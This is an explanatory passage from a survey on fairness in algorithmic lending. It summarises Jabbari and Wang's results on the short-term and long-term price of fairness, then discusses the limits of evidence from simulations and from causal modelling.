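Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, use a version of Liu and colleagues' lending model to study the price of fairness, which is the share of the best possible utility that a lender loses, in the worst case, by meeting a fairness constraint. Their constraint limits the difference between the groups' average scores after the lender's decisions, not the difference between their error rates.

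In a single round, the relative loss from the fairness constraint can approach 100% as the allowed difference in false positive rates shrinks to zero, even when the two groups have almost identical scores.

Jabbari and Wang find that a lender can do much better over many rounds by investing in borrowers. It lends to people who are profitable now, and also to unprofitable people if a loan is likely to raise their scores. Scores have a maximum, so borrowers from both groups gather near the top, where they are most profitable. The early losses are then small compared with the later gains.

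The main theorem applies only to very safe borrowers. The chance that a borrower defaults must be at most β / (N × the maximum score), where β is a lower bound on the advantaged group's head start in scores among people worth lending to, and N is a large constant. If scores go up to 100, β is 5 points and N is only 10, the limit is 0.5%. A lender would lose money on such a borrower only if a default cost more than about 200 times the profit on a repaid loan. The theorem therefore covers few of the risky loans that most people would think of as an investment in a disadvantaged group. It also guarantees only that the gap in average scores shrinks by β / 2, or 2.5 points in this example. A second theorem has milder assumptions about risk and reduces the price to zero, but it requires the lender to observe many outcomes for each borrower before updating a score.

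In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, one of which maximised immediate profit. The success probabilities in the simulation did not meet all of the main theorem's assumptions, so the result may hold more widely than the proof does. It is unclear whether the result would hold for equal FPRs, because the lender may never select some people who would have repaid, and these wrongful refusals could remain more common in one group even if average scores converged.

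### How much simulations can show

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematical models or simulations. Even Liu and colleagues' experiment, which used real credit scores and repayment records, assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If a default lowered the score by only 75 points, a loan would raise the expected score of anyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying. If it lowered the score by 300 points, that threshold would be 80%. The same lending policy could therefore appear to help borrowers under one assumption and harm them under the other.

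A model like this can prove that a constraint may backfire, but it can't show how often that happens. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) recommend drawing a diagram of the assumed causes and effects, so that other researchers can see and change the assumptions. If researchers know how a population responds to decisions, they can simulate a new policy. If they don't, they can try to estimate the new policy's effects from data collected under an earlier one, but the data will lack the relevant outcomes for people whom the two policies would treat differently.

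Real populations also change for reasons unrelated to the rule. The survey gives the example of loan applicants, whose profile may shift with the economy or with who decides to apply. An analyst comparing error rates before and after a new rule could therefore mistake the effects of a recession for the effects of the rule. An agency could separate the two by first introducing the rule in randomly selected offices.
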